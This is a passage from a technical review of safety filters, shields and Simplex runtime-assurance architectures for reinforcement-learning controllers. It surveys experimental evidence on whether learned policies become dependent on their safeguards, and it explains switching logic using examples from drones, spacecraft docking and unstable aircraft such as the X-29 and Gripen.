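| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

The policy trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 achieved a return 7% higher in simulation and 20% higher on the real drone than a policy trained with no regard for safety. It also halved the command changes in simulation. But a policy trained without the filter, using a simple penalty for breaking the limits (0.1 in simulation and 1 for the real drone), came within 2% of the filter-trained policy's return in both settings and flew more smoothly. Most of the filter-trained policy's gain therefore comes from comparing it with a weak alternative.

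The small remaining advantage came with heavy reliance on the filter, as the filter-off column shows. The policy with the highest filtered return in simulation had learned to depend on the filter so much that its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without it. The theorem assumes the same filter in training and use, but the researchers used a slightly different one in each, looking one step ahead in training and two in testing. The gains persisted despite that change.

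*FAITH* comes closer to isolating the benefit of adapting to overrides. It compares the full method with a version whose task policy did not train through the filter. Both versions used a filter in deployment. On Car-Circle, omitting this training cut the return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.44%. On the point-on-a-line task, the score fell from −220.64 to −230.45. Some of this loss may reflect a worse filter, since the filter learns from data the task policy generates. The results also come from only three seeds, and the Car-Circle returns without filtered training varied widely.

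In the robot games of *Turning Safety into Competence*, adding a filter after training did little for performance. Two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the other's touchdown line first, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained one set of policies through a filter and others with four standard methods, such as penalising violations. They entered the standard policies with and without the same filter in a round-robin tournament in which each entry played 31,200 games.

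The policies trained through the filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. Adding the filter to the standard policies raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, but the best of these filtered policies won only 53.5% of its games. The researchers attribute this to policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which triggered frequent overrides.

In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter only after training could reduce performance without improving safety. The strongest standard method, which had trained by ending each episode at the first violation, saw its win rate fall from 68.1% to 46.0% when the filter was added, while its safe rate stayed at about 69%.

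The researchers also extended the filtered-MDP theorem to two-player games. If neither player can gain by changing policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This again assumes perfect filters, and the safe rate of 90.0% shows that the real ones fell short. The tournament also does not isolate the effect of adapting to overrides, because the winning policies, unlike the filtered standard ones, had explored safely throughout training and had no penalty for violations in their reward.

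### Learning from safer experience

A filter can speed up learning by preventing crashes that would cut episodes short or fill the training data with useless experience. The speedup is clearer in learning curves than in final scores.

Training with the safeguard helps more when earning more reward also raises the risk of an accident. Oh and colleagues found that the simulating filter made learning much faster on Circle but had less effect on Goal. On Circle, driving faster earns more reward but makes it easier to hit the wall, so an unfiltered learner keeps having accidents as it improves. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids every obstacle anyway.

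In the Crazyflie simulation, the drone broke its limits on 82.8% of steps during ordinary training, compared with 0.22% during filtered training with a correction penalty of 1. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, ordinary training needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as training with filtered actions and safe starting states. But each step of the full method took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return would take roughly twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator they used to prepare for real flights, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step. The saving in steps would matter more on a physical robot, where each trial is slow and a crash is expensive.

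Some of this gain does not require the component to rely on its safeguard. The researchers tested their three measures separately and in combination, and found that safe starting states significantly improved learning speed and final return. This measure uses the filter only to choose where an episode begins, so the component can still experience the consequences of its mistakes.

Two other studies also found benefits from training with a filter. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on filters for discrete actions, agents in a grid world had to avoid slipping into lava. Filtered agents reached high reward early, while unfiltered agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) found that a filter sped up training for a drifting car and raised its average reward. The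 filter made large corrections at first and fewer as the policy improved, so a component that learns faster with a safeguard need not end up triggering it constantly.

Engineers may also be able to keep the benefit of safer exploration after removing the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains a robot with a filter and a reward term that discourages interventions, then deploys the robot without the filter.

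### Training effort freed for the task

A third possible gain is that the component can use its training to learn the task instead of learning to avoid danger. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives this explanation for agents that quickly learned to reach a goal while a shield kept them away from an adversary. The study of robot games gives the same explanation for why feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in policies trained through the filter. Neither study separates this effect from the effect of safer exploration.

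An experiment on communication-efficient control gives stronger evidence that a safeguard can improve training even if it rarely acts later. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce communication but make it easier to lose balance. If the safeguard predicts too large a tilt, it switches to a simple stabilising controller and the shortest interval, and the learner receives a large penalty.

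The researchers compared this method with separate policies that had neither the override nor the penalty, using three seeds for each. Without the safeguard, the average interval fell on all three systems:

| System | Interval with safeguard | Interval without safeguard | Steps overridden with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.37% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.04% |
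| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.96% |

Because the safeguard overrode so few steps in the finished policies, most of the difference probably arose during training. The researchers removed both the override and the penalty, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible. In another of their tests, policies trained with an adjustable penalty but no override averaged 0.304, 0.149 and 0.188 seconds on the same systems. A penalty alone did worse than no safeguard at all on the cart and the quadrotor, which suggests that the override mattered.

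Haroon and colleagues argue that a hard override lets the learner commit to long intervals without hedging against violations. This is consistent with the idea that the safeguard frees the learner's effort, but the override also made exploration safer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The gain in interval length did not carry over to a more complex quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which they trained with a different algorithm. Removing the safeguard there left the average interval almost unchanged, at 0.310 seconds compared with 0.302, but roughly doubled a measure of the drone's tilt.

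In the Crazyflie study, researchers varied the correction penalty while keeping the filter in place, which allows a rough estimate of how much the system gains when the component does not have to work to avoid interventions. Exploration was equally safe at every penalty, but a higher penalty made the component do more to avoid interventions itself. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return from 214.1 to 210.7, a loss of 1.6% that is well within the variation between runs. Raising it to 100 lowered the return to 202.4. At a penalty of 10, the component still broke the safety limits when the filter was off, but its average return did not fall. On this task, then, the component could give up most of its reliance on the filter, as measured by return, while the complete system performed almost as well.

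## What happens when the safeguard is removed

Some components fail as soon as the safeguard they were trained with is removed, while others keep working as before. Hamilton and colleagues found both outcomes in their 880-agent study, sometimes after very similar training.

### The 880-agent study

Each agent learned one of three simulated tasks. The easiest was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps. The other two were to dock a spacecraft, one in two dimensions and one in three. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that dropped as it approached.

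Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five ways:

- without the safeguard
- without the safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking the safety limits
- with the safeguard
- with the safeguard and a penalty for each intervention
- with the safeguard, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one

The docking experiments used four kinds of safeguard. A *simplex* safeguard hands control to a fallback, while an *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. Each came in an *explicit* version, which uses a set of safe states defined in advance, and an *implicit* version, which simulates the fallback to see whether it could still keep the craft safe.

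The study also compared two learning algorithms, the on-policy PPO and the off-policy SAC. The docking experiments covered 80 combinations of task, training method, safeguard and algorithm. The pendulum experiments, which used one safeguard and four of the training methods, added eight more. Training each combination with ten random seeds produced 880 agents.

With PPO and the implicit simplex safeguard, the effect of removing the safeguard ranged from none to a large drop in success. Pendulum agents succeeded in every run with the safeguard on or off, whether or not training penalised interventions. In 2D docking, agents trained with the safeguard and no penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with it on and 34% with it off. In 3D docking, agents trained with an intervention penalty succeeded in 89% of runs with the safeguard on and 92% with it off.

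The finished agents in the pendulum result never triggered the safeguard, so removing it changed nothing. But agents could still come to rely on it in this task. PPO agents that learned from executed actions needed about 28 interventions per run, and without the safeguard they lost the pendulum after an average of 65 steps. SAC agents trained the same way kept it up for all 200 steps, which fits the earlier point that learning from executed actions suits off-policy algorithms such as SAC.

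### How much of the fall comes from training

In the table's 2D docking results, PPO agents trained with the safeguard succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. Much of that drop may not come from training with the safeguard, because the success rate of agents trained without it also fell, from 73% to 27%.

| Safeguard | Trained with it | Trained with it and an intervention penalty | Trained without it | Trained without it, with a violation penalty |
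|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 60% → 47% | 67% → 68% |
| Implicit simplex | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 73% → 27% | 91% → 93% |
| Explicit ASIF | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 61% → 37% | 68% → 69% |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 49% → 20% | 78% → 76% |

The ASIF rows give the clearest evidence that training caused reliance. Agents trained with these safeguards and no penalty fell by 73 to 77 percentage points, compared with 24 to 29 points for agents trained with neither safeguard nor penalty.

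Differences of 25 points or less between rows may have nothing to do with the safeguard. The agents in the last column never trained with one, so the type of safeguard should not affect their results once it is off. Yet their success rates without it ranged from 68% to 93% across groups of ten agents.

The last column is also the fairest comparison for a designer, because those agents had a reason to learn safe behaviour. In the implicit simplex row, they succeeded about as often as the reliant agents while the safeguard was on. The reliant agents finished about a third sooner, averaging 483 steps per run instead of 709. Without the safeguard, however, the reliant agents succeeded in 34% of runs, compared with 93% for the agents in the last column.

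### Seed, algorithm and type of safeguard

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the safeguard, with the outcome varying by random seed. Their published averages do not show how dependence varied between agents. An average success rate of 34% across ten agents could mean that three or four dock reliably and the others never do, or that each docks about a third of the time. A team that tests every agent could find a safe one in the first case but not in the second.

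The researchers also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. This is weak evidence that SAC protects against dependence, because no group of SAC agents docked in more than 6% of 2D runs even with the safeguard on, so their success rate had almost no room to fall. The researchers note that the reward had been designed with PPO in mind.

They recommend explicit simplex safeguards for training agents that will not become dependent on them. They say a simplex safeguard intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more for itself, whereas an ASIF restricts the agent more and produces more repetitive data.

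The size of the penalty may also matter. The reward function deducted 0.001 for each intervention but at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. In 2D tests with the explicit simplex safeguard on, agents trained without penalties lost roughly 0.1 per intervention, so they seem to have exceeded the limit before it acted. With the implicit version, they lost almost nothing. If the same happened during training, penalised agents behind the explicit version faced a penalty about 100 times as strong as those behind the implicit one. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

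Task complexity does not predict the outcome either. In 3D docking, the success rate of agents trained without a penalty fell by only 5 to 14 points when the safeguard was removed, for three of the four safeguards tested. The fourth, the implicit ASIF, intervened at every step. Agents trained without it but with a violation penalty succeeded in 3% of runs with it on and 80% with it off. An on/off test can therefore also show that a safeguard is making a good component fail most of the time.

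### Removing the shield in a game of Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested an agent with its shield on and off in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. Whenever the agent's snake nears a crossing, the shield calculates how likely each route is to end in a collision within a set number of steps, and blocks the routes that are too risky.

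The first agent used a simple form of Q-learning. An agent trained with the shield and tested with it still on won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without it won 54. These games measured the benefit of using the shield but did not test the effect of removing it.

The researchers then trained four deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The reward encouraged the agents to take risks by cutting off the opponent. Two of the agents trained with what the researchers call an *informed* shield, which deducted 100 points for every action it blocked. One of these shields blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the other allowed risks of up to 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

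| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| 1% shield, blocked actions penalised | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| 50% shield, blocked actions penalised | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

The agent trained without a shield did best once the shield was off. Agents trained behind the 1% shield won 172 fewer games than that agent when trained without a penalty and 94 fewer when trained with one, so the penalty closed a little under half of the gap. Agents trained with the penalty behind the more permissive shield won 129 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield.

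With the shield on, no agent lost through a collision, and the differences between the four results could have been due to chance. Training with the shield did not clearly improve these agents when the shield stayed on, and it made them substantially worse when the shield was removed. However, every shielded agent earned more reward during training, so training with the shield could still be worthwhile if training games were costly.

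Könighofer and colleagues suggest why the penalty worked only partly. An unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes a crash, while a shielded agent loses them for an earlier move that might lead to one. The shielded agent may find it harder to learn what is dangerous from this less direct signal. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs one after training.

### Switching the shield off during training

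An agent that keeps learning may recover after losing its shield. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this on six grid-world tasks in which the agent could not see the full state, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a robot outside its field of view. They removed the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it.

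The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

The shield prevented every violation while it was on, so all 1,867 violations in the sudden case must have come in the last 4,000 episodes. The agents went from no violations to an average of nearly one every two episodes. Even so, they ended up safer than agents that had never had a shield. Many of these tasks rarely give a reward, and unshielded agents often failed to learn them well. In one task, they learned only to hide in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach.

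This seems to conflict with the Snake results, where unshielded training produced the safest unprotected agent. But the Snake agents could learn the game well without a shield, and the researchers tested them without further training, whereas the grid-world agents had thousands of episodes to correct their mistakes. A deployed component with fixed behaviour cannot correct its mistakes, and if its safeguard breaks unexpectedly, it loses protection all at once rather than gradually.

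### Why the failure comes without warning

With a safeguard on, the system corrects a dangerous proposal and the component continues from a safe state. Without it, the same proposal can end the run. Suppose a component makes a fatal proposal in 1% of steps, independently each time. Only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its unprotected 100-step runs would survive. The true figure could be lower, because the first uncorrected mistake may lead to states the component never saw in training.

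An agent's performance with the safeguard on reveals little about how it will perform without it. In the Snake study, the agent with the most wins behind the shield had the second fewest without it. Training rewards reveal little either, because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

A safeguard can also make an undertrained component look competent to someone who sees it run only with the safeguard on. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios. The policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per scenario without the filter and had none with it.

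Task success can stay high even with the filter off. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, the policy that collided in 98% of episodes without the filter still brought every robot to its goal.

The number of interventions is sometimes a better warning of reliance than the success rate. With the implicit simplex safeguard active in 2D docking, the reliant agents triggered 137 interventions per run, while agents trained without the safeguard and penalised for violations triggered fewer than one. Their success rates were nearly the same, at 92% and 91%.

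With the explicit ASIF, however, the number of interventions was a much less useful measure. Agents trained with that safeguard and an intervention penalty triggered 199 interventions per run, compared with 135 for agents trained without it and penalised for violations. The average correction was similar, at 0.27 and 0.24. Yet with the safeguard off, the agents trained with it broke the safety limits on 153 steps per run, while those trained without it did so on about one. Frequent interventions therefore do not show whether a component could operate safely on its own.

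### Newer tests and larger systems

*CBF-RL*, a more recent paper, found a similar drop in a simulated robot trained to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In tests on 1,000 random layouts, a policy trained with only a filter succeeded in 98.8% with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy that had never trained with a filter succeeded in 51.4%. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain why the filter-trained policy did worse than the one trained without a filter, which suggests that training with the filter did harm. Adding a safety term to the reward raised success with the filter off to 92.7%.

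Tests on larger or physical systems have mostly measured how much protection a safeguard gives. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Turning the shield off raised the collision rate from 27% to 66% but left task success almost unchanged, at 63% compared with 61%. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), policies on real robots completed about 80% of tasks with or without a filter that slowed them near people. Both studies appear to have added the safeguard to finished policies, so they cannot show whether a large model would come to rely on a safeguard during training.

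The small experiments cannot settle that question. The docking agents used networks with two layers of 64 units and received at most six numbers describing the craft's position and velocity. Hamilton and colleagues reasoned that a trend that held across their three tasks would probably hold in more complex ones, but reliance did not follow a consistent trend across those three. Earlier training may give a large model knowledge of hazards, which could make it less dependent on a safeguard than a small network trained from scratch. But a large model could also learn subtler ways to exploit the safeguard.

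The tests may understate the danger because they generally start each run with the safeguard already off and the system in a safe state. A real safeguard can fail mid-run, when a component that relies on it may already be in a situation that only the safeguard could get it out of. For example, the barrier car is in far more danger if its automatic brake fails at full speed than if the brake is missing while the car is parked.

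Small tests also tend to miss rare failures. An agent that completes 100 unprotected runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable in a game of Snake, but a spacecraft operator would need far more runs before treating the agent as safe without its safeguard.

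## Simplex and other designs that pair an unproven controller with a proven one

Testing can miss rare failures, and it is usually impractical to prove that a large neural network will never make a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex* architecture, in which engineers pair a complex controller with a much simpler one that they have proved safe. The system switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause trouble that the simple one couldn't undo.

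Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi presented Simplex in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* as a way to upgrade a working system with new commercial parts, some of which would inevitably contain bugs. Its original purpose had nothing to do with machine learning. Barron Associates, which developed runtime assurance for the US Air Force, traces its approach to Simplex. Existing methods could not certify highly complex autonomous aircraft, so the company's design surrounds an uncertified controller with a certified monitor and a certified backup.

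### A slow program that guarantees a fast one

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a system that sorts lists. The system must put the items in the right order, and users would like it to do so quickly. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify. A faster method is too complicated to verify, so nobody can be sure it always works.

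The system tries the fast program first but lets it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. A verified checker then goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the program fails the check or exceeds a time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead.

The output is correct no matter how bad the fast program is. Sha notes that this guarantee would hold even if a person did the sorting. But the speed depends on the fast program. If it usually works, the system is nearly as fast as that program alone. If it always fails, the system is slower than bubble sort alone, because bubble sort starts on each list only after the fast program has failed.

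### How Simplex decides when to switch

A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Following Sha's rule, Simplex rejects any command that might prevent the system from recovering afterward and accepts all others, even if they might be wrong.

The *advanced controller* is the unproven one, such as a learned component. The *baseline controller* is the proven fallback. The *decision module*, which engineers must also verify, chooses between them using the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. At each check, the system goes through four steps:

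1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where that command could take the system by the next check.
3. If every predicted state lies in the recoverable region, the system carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region *R* as the largest set that contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves under the baseline controller. In symbols, if *s* is in *R*, then so is *f*(*s*, β(*s*)), where β(*s*) is the baseline controller's command and *f* gives the state one step later. *R* can be smaller than Ω*, the set of states that some policy could keep safe, because it includes only states that this particular baseline controller can keep safe. A less capable baseline controller therefore forces the system to switch to it earlier.

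When the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can calculate a suitable region. Foo describes the method in a presentation of Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The limits form a many-sided shape in the space of possible states. Software finds the largest ellipsoid inside that shape that the system will never leave under the baseline controller. The edge of the ellipsoid becomes the switching boundary, because switching at the edge of the outer shape would be too late.

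### The switching distance for the barrier car

Suppose the car from the opening example is travelling at 20 m/s and its emergency brake can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Phan and colleagues use the standard formula for braking distance, *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is speed and *b* is deceleration. By this formula, the car needs 20²/10 = 40 metres to stop.

The decision module has to act before that point because it checks the car only every 0.1 seconds. Until the next check, the driving program might accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The car would then travel

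20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres

and reach 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/10 = 41.209 metres. The total is 43.224 metres, so the fallback must take over about 43.2 metres from the barrier.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the driving program works or how it was trained. The only fact it uses about the car's behaviour before the switch is the maximum acceleration, which the engine limits. If the module can detect that the program is set to hold the car's speed, it can wait until 42 metres to take over. If it checks only once a second, it has to allow for a full second of acceleration and take over at 74.4 metres.

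The result depends on the brakes. If a wet road reduced the deceleration to 4 m/s², a car that accelerated until the last possible check would hit the barrier at about 9 m/s. The module also needs an accurate position for the car. In a laboratory where Crenshaw worked, small automated cars sometimes collided. She applied Simplex to the vision system that located them and had it report a confidence level for each position, so other parts of the system could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

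### Why the backup should be simple

Engineers could instead try to gain reliability by writing several complex controllers and taking a majority vote. Sha's argument against this starts from three assumptions, which University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his, lists. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, and every project has a limited budget. A simple formula consistent with these assumptions gives the probability that software runs for a time *t* without failing:

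*R*(*t*) = e<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>

Here *C* is the software's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. If three teams split one budget equally, each version gets a third of the effort, so it fails three times as often.

The table extends a worked example from the University of Illinois's *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017). One complex controller built with the full budget fails once every ten years on average. The simple backup is a tenth as complex.

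| Design | Works for 1 year | Works for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% | 22.3% |
| Three voting controllers, full budget for each | 97.5% | 12.7% |
| Three voting controllers, one budget shared equally | 83.3% | under 0.1% |
| Complex controller and simple backup, full budget for each | 99.9% | 89.2% |
| Complex controller and simple backup, one budget shared equally | 99.6% | 75.4% |

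Voting does badly over 15 years because at least two of the three controllers must still work, and by then each one has probably failed. The design with a backup needs only one working controller. The backup alone would have an 86.1% chance of lasting 15 years on a full budget, so it accounts for nearly all of the design's 89.2% chance.

These figures assume that the controllers fail independently and that the switch never fails. They also count the system as working when only the backup still runs, although the backup may then only keep the system safe.

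The same Illinois slides give the rule "Use but do not depend on less reliable components". Under this rule, a learned driving program may depend on a verified emergency brake, but the brake must not depend on the program. If the brake took its speed reading from the program, one error in the program could cause both to fail.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight-control software. The normal controller is new and complex, and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise, so that the secondary controller could take over.

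### Safety does not require a good component, but performance does

The safety proof for Simplex assumes nothing about the advanced controller. It could be a carefully trained network, a random number generator or a policy that has learned to rely on being stopped. The system stays safe as long as the baseline controller, the decision module and the model of the system are sound.

Good performance, however, requires an advanced controller that seldom triggers the switch, such as the robot policies that learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two controllers need not offer equivalent functions, which lets engineers choose a fallback simple enough to prove. But with a simpler fallback, the system may lose most of its abilities during an intervention. In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller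 then stayed disabled until someone turned it back on, so one unsafe proposal could end the mission.

How much performance a system loses by relying on its safeguard therefore depends on what the fallback does. The brake-reliant car triggers the switch on every run, but it loses little time because it has to brake before the barrier anyway. A delivery robot whose fallback is to stop and wait for help would make no deliveries if it triggered the switch on every trip, even if its safety proof were as strong as the car's.

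### Black-Box Simplex: checking the fallback's plan

Simplex needs a baseline controller that engineers can prove safe in advance, but for many nonlinear systems there is no direct way to build one. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for advance proof by checking the baseline controller's plans while the system runs.

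The advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller then produces a sequence that begins with that command and continues with a plan for reaching safety. For the barrier car, the sequence might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stopped". The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system would stay safe throughout and could then safely repeat the last command forever.

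If the module accepts the sequence, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If it rejects the sequence, or cannot finish checking in time, it carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted. Suppose the car is 43.3 metres from the barrier at 20 m/s. The module accepts the plan above because accelerating and then stopping needs only 43.2 metres. At the next check, it would reject further acceleration, and the car would brake as the stored plan specifies.

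Mehmood and colleagues proved separate theorems about safety and performance. The safety theorem holds whatever either controller does, provided that the system starts with a safe plan and its decision module never accepts an unsafe one. By induction, the system always has a safe plan in store, because the module only replaces one safe plan with another.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but make the advanced controller useless. Under the second theorem, on *transparency*, the advanced controller keeps full control when every command it proposes leaves the system able to recover, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. An advanced controller that relies on being overridden breaks the first condition, so it loses the guarantee of full control but keeps the guarantee of safety.

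In simulations of F-16 aircraft flying towards the same point, the baseline controller was an existing collision-avoidance system built from neural networks. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft used the system on its own, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, closer than the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex used the same networks but required 1,500 feet of separation, and the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. It also kept 15 aircraft safely apart in a test where the original system failed.

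The checks also let the aircraft fly more directly. With four aircraft, the original system was safe but kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex allowed them to come within 1,600 feet, so it changed their intended routes much less.

The runtime checks reduce what engineers have to prove about the baseline controller, but the checks still require an accurate model of the system and enough computing time. With seven robots and uncertain measurements, predicting the robots' possible future positions took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Mehmood and colleagues warn that how practical the approach is depends on how efficiently the module can make such predictions, which are harder to make for complex nonlinear systems with uncertainty.

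### Neural Simplex: retraining the component after an intervention

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the advanced controller as soon as that controller proposes a safe action, but it doesn't change the controller. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues developed, uses each intervention to train the learned controller so that it won't require another.

While the baseline controller is in charge, the learned controller keeps proposing actions. The system simulates each action for a single step instead of carrying it out, and records the predicted result. Training penalises proposals that would lead out of the recoverable region and rewards safe ones that perform well. Training the learned controller to copy the baseline's actions would be simpler, but it might teach it to perform as modestly as the baseline.

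The system returns control to the learned controller when it is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the learned controller would not trigger another switch soon. These conditions prevent rapid switching back and forth. They do not affect safety, because the original check still applies after control returns.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned in a safe direction and drove clear. The safeguard intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then compared the learned controller before and after retraining by running it without the safeguard from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable move from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.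 Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover met in use.

A separate experiment with an inverted pendulum shows why the record of each intervention matters. In one version, the baseline controller's action replaced each unsafe proposal, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the system safely ended the episode after an unsafe proposal, and the learner trained on that proposal with a large penalty. The researchers tested both versions with two learning algorithms. Policies trained on the replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the penalised policies never did.

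This fits the earlier point about learning only from executed actions. But the test ended at the first unrecoverable proposal, so it does not show how often the pendulum would have fallen.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied the same retraining to a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with several energy sources. The retraining was effective at preventing further violations. The safeguard switched to the proven controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so the learned controller stayed in control for most of the time it safely could.

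Neural Simplex reduces the controller's reliance on its safeguard during operation but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. The retrained rover still made an unrecoverable move in 0.8% of runs without the safeguard, and retraining depends on a simulator that correctly predicts the results of dangerous actions.

### Aircraft that cannot fly without their computers

Aircraft designers have accepted complete dependence on a control system for decades. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the text of a 1989 lecture by a control engineer at Honeywell, explains the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

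An aircraft is unstable when the lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If the nose rises slightly, the extra lift pushes it up further. Designers traditionally avoided this with a tail that pushes downwards, but the downward force works against the lift and the tail adds weight. A less stable aircraft loses less lift to the tail, can have a lighter tail, and can manoeuvre and respond faster.

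The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable at some speeds that a small disturbance in pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not do for long. The flight computers also had little room for error. Phase margin measures how much extra delay a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Military standards required 45 degrees, but the best design Stein calculated for the X-29's hardware reached about 35, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption.

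Because a failed controller could kill the pilot, designers could not rely on a single computer. Stein estimates that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. The X-29 had three digital channels that voted on each command, so it could keep flying if one failed. If each channel failed once every 10,000 hours, the chance of two failing independently in the same hour would be about 3 in 100 million.

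Voting cannot detect a design error that all the channels share. The X-29 therefore also carried three analogue backup channels with much simpler control laws, following the same reasoning as Sha's simple core. These backups still had to stabilise the aircraft, because it was unstable without active control.

Sweden's Gripen fighter, which was also unstable, had the same combination of three digital and three analogue channels. Even so, one crashed while landing in February 1989 and another during a flying display over Stockholm in August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993), the Swedish accident board's report on the second crash, attributes both crashes to shortcomings in the control system. The board found that the second aircraft had worked as designed, apart from a display fault that did not contribute to the crash.

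The pilot and the stabilising system shared control surfaces, which had a limited speed. As the pilot came out of a slow turn over Stockholm, his large, quick stick movements required the surfaces to move faster than they could. The aircraft responded late, his corrections came at the wrong moments, and the swings grew. Within about 2.5 seconds of oscillation, the nose had risen too far to recover. A warning appeared only after the aircraft was out of control. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about 15 people on the ground reported injuries.

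The developers had known the aircraft could pitch up beyond recovery, but thought the margin was sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to steer in a way that would cause this. Safety therefore depended on an assumption about the pilot, who corresponds to the advanced controller in Simplex. A Simplex design would have had to keep the aircraft recoverable whatever the pilot did with the stick.

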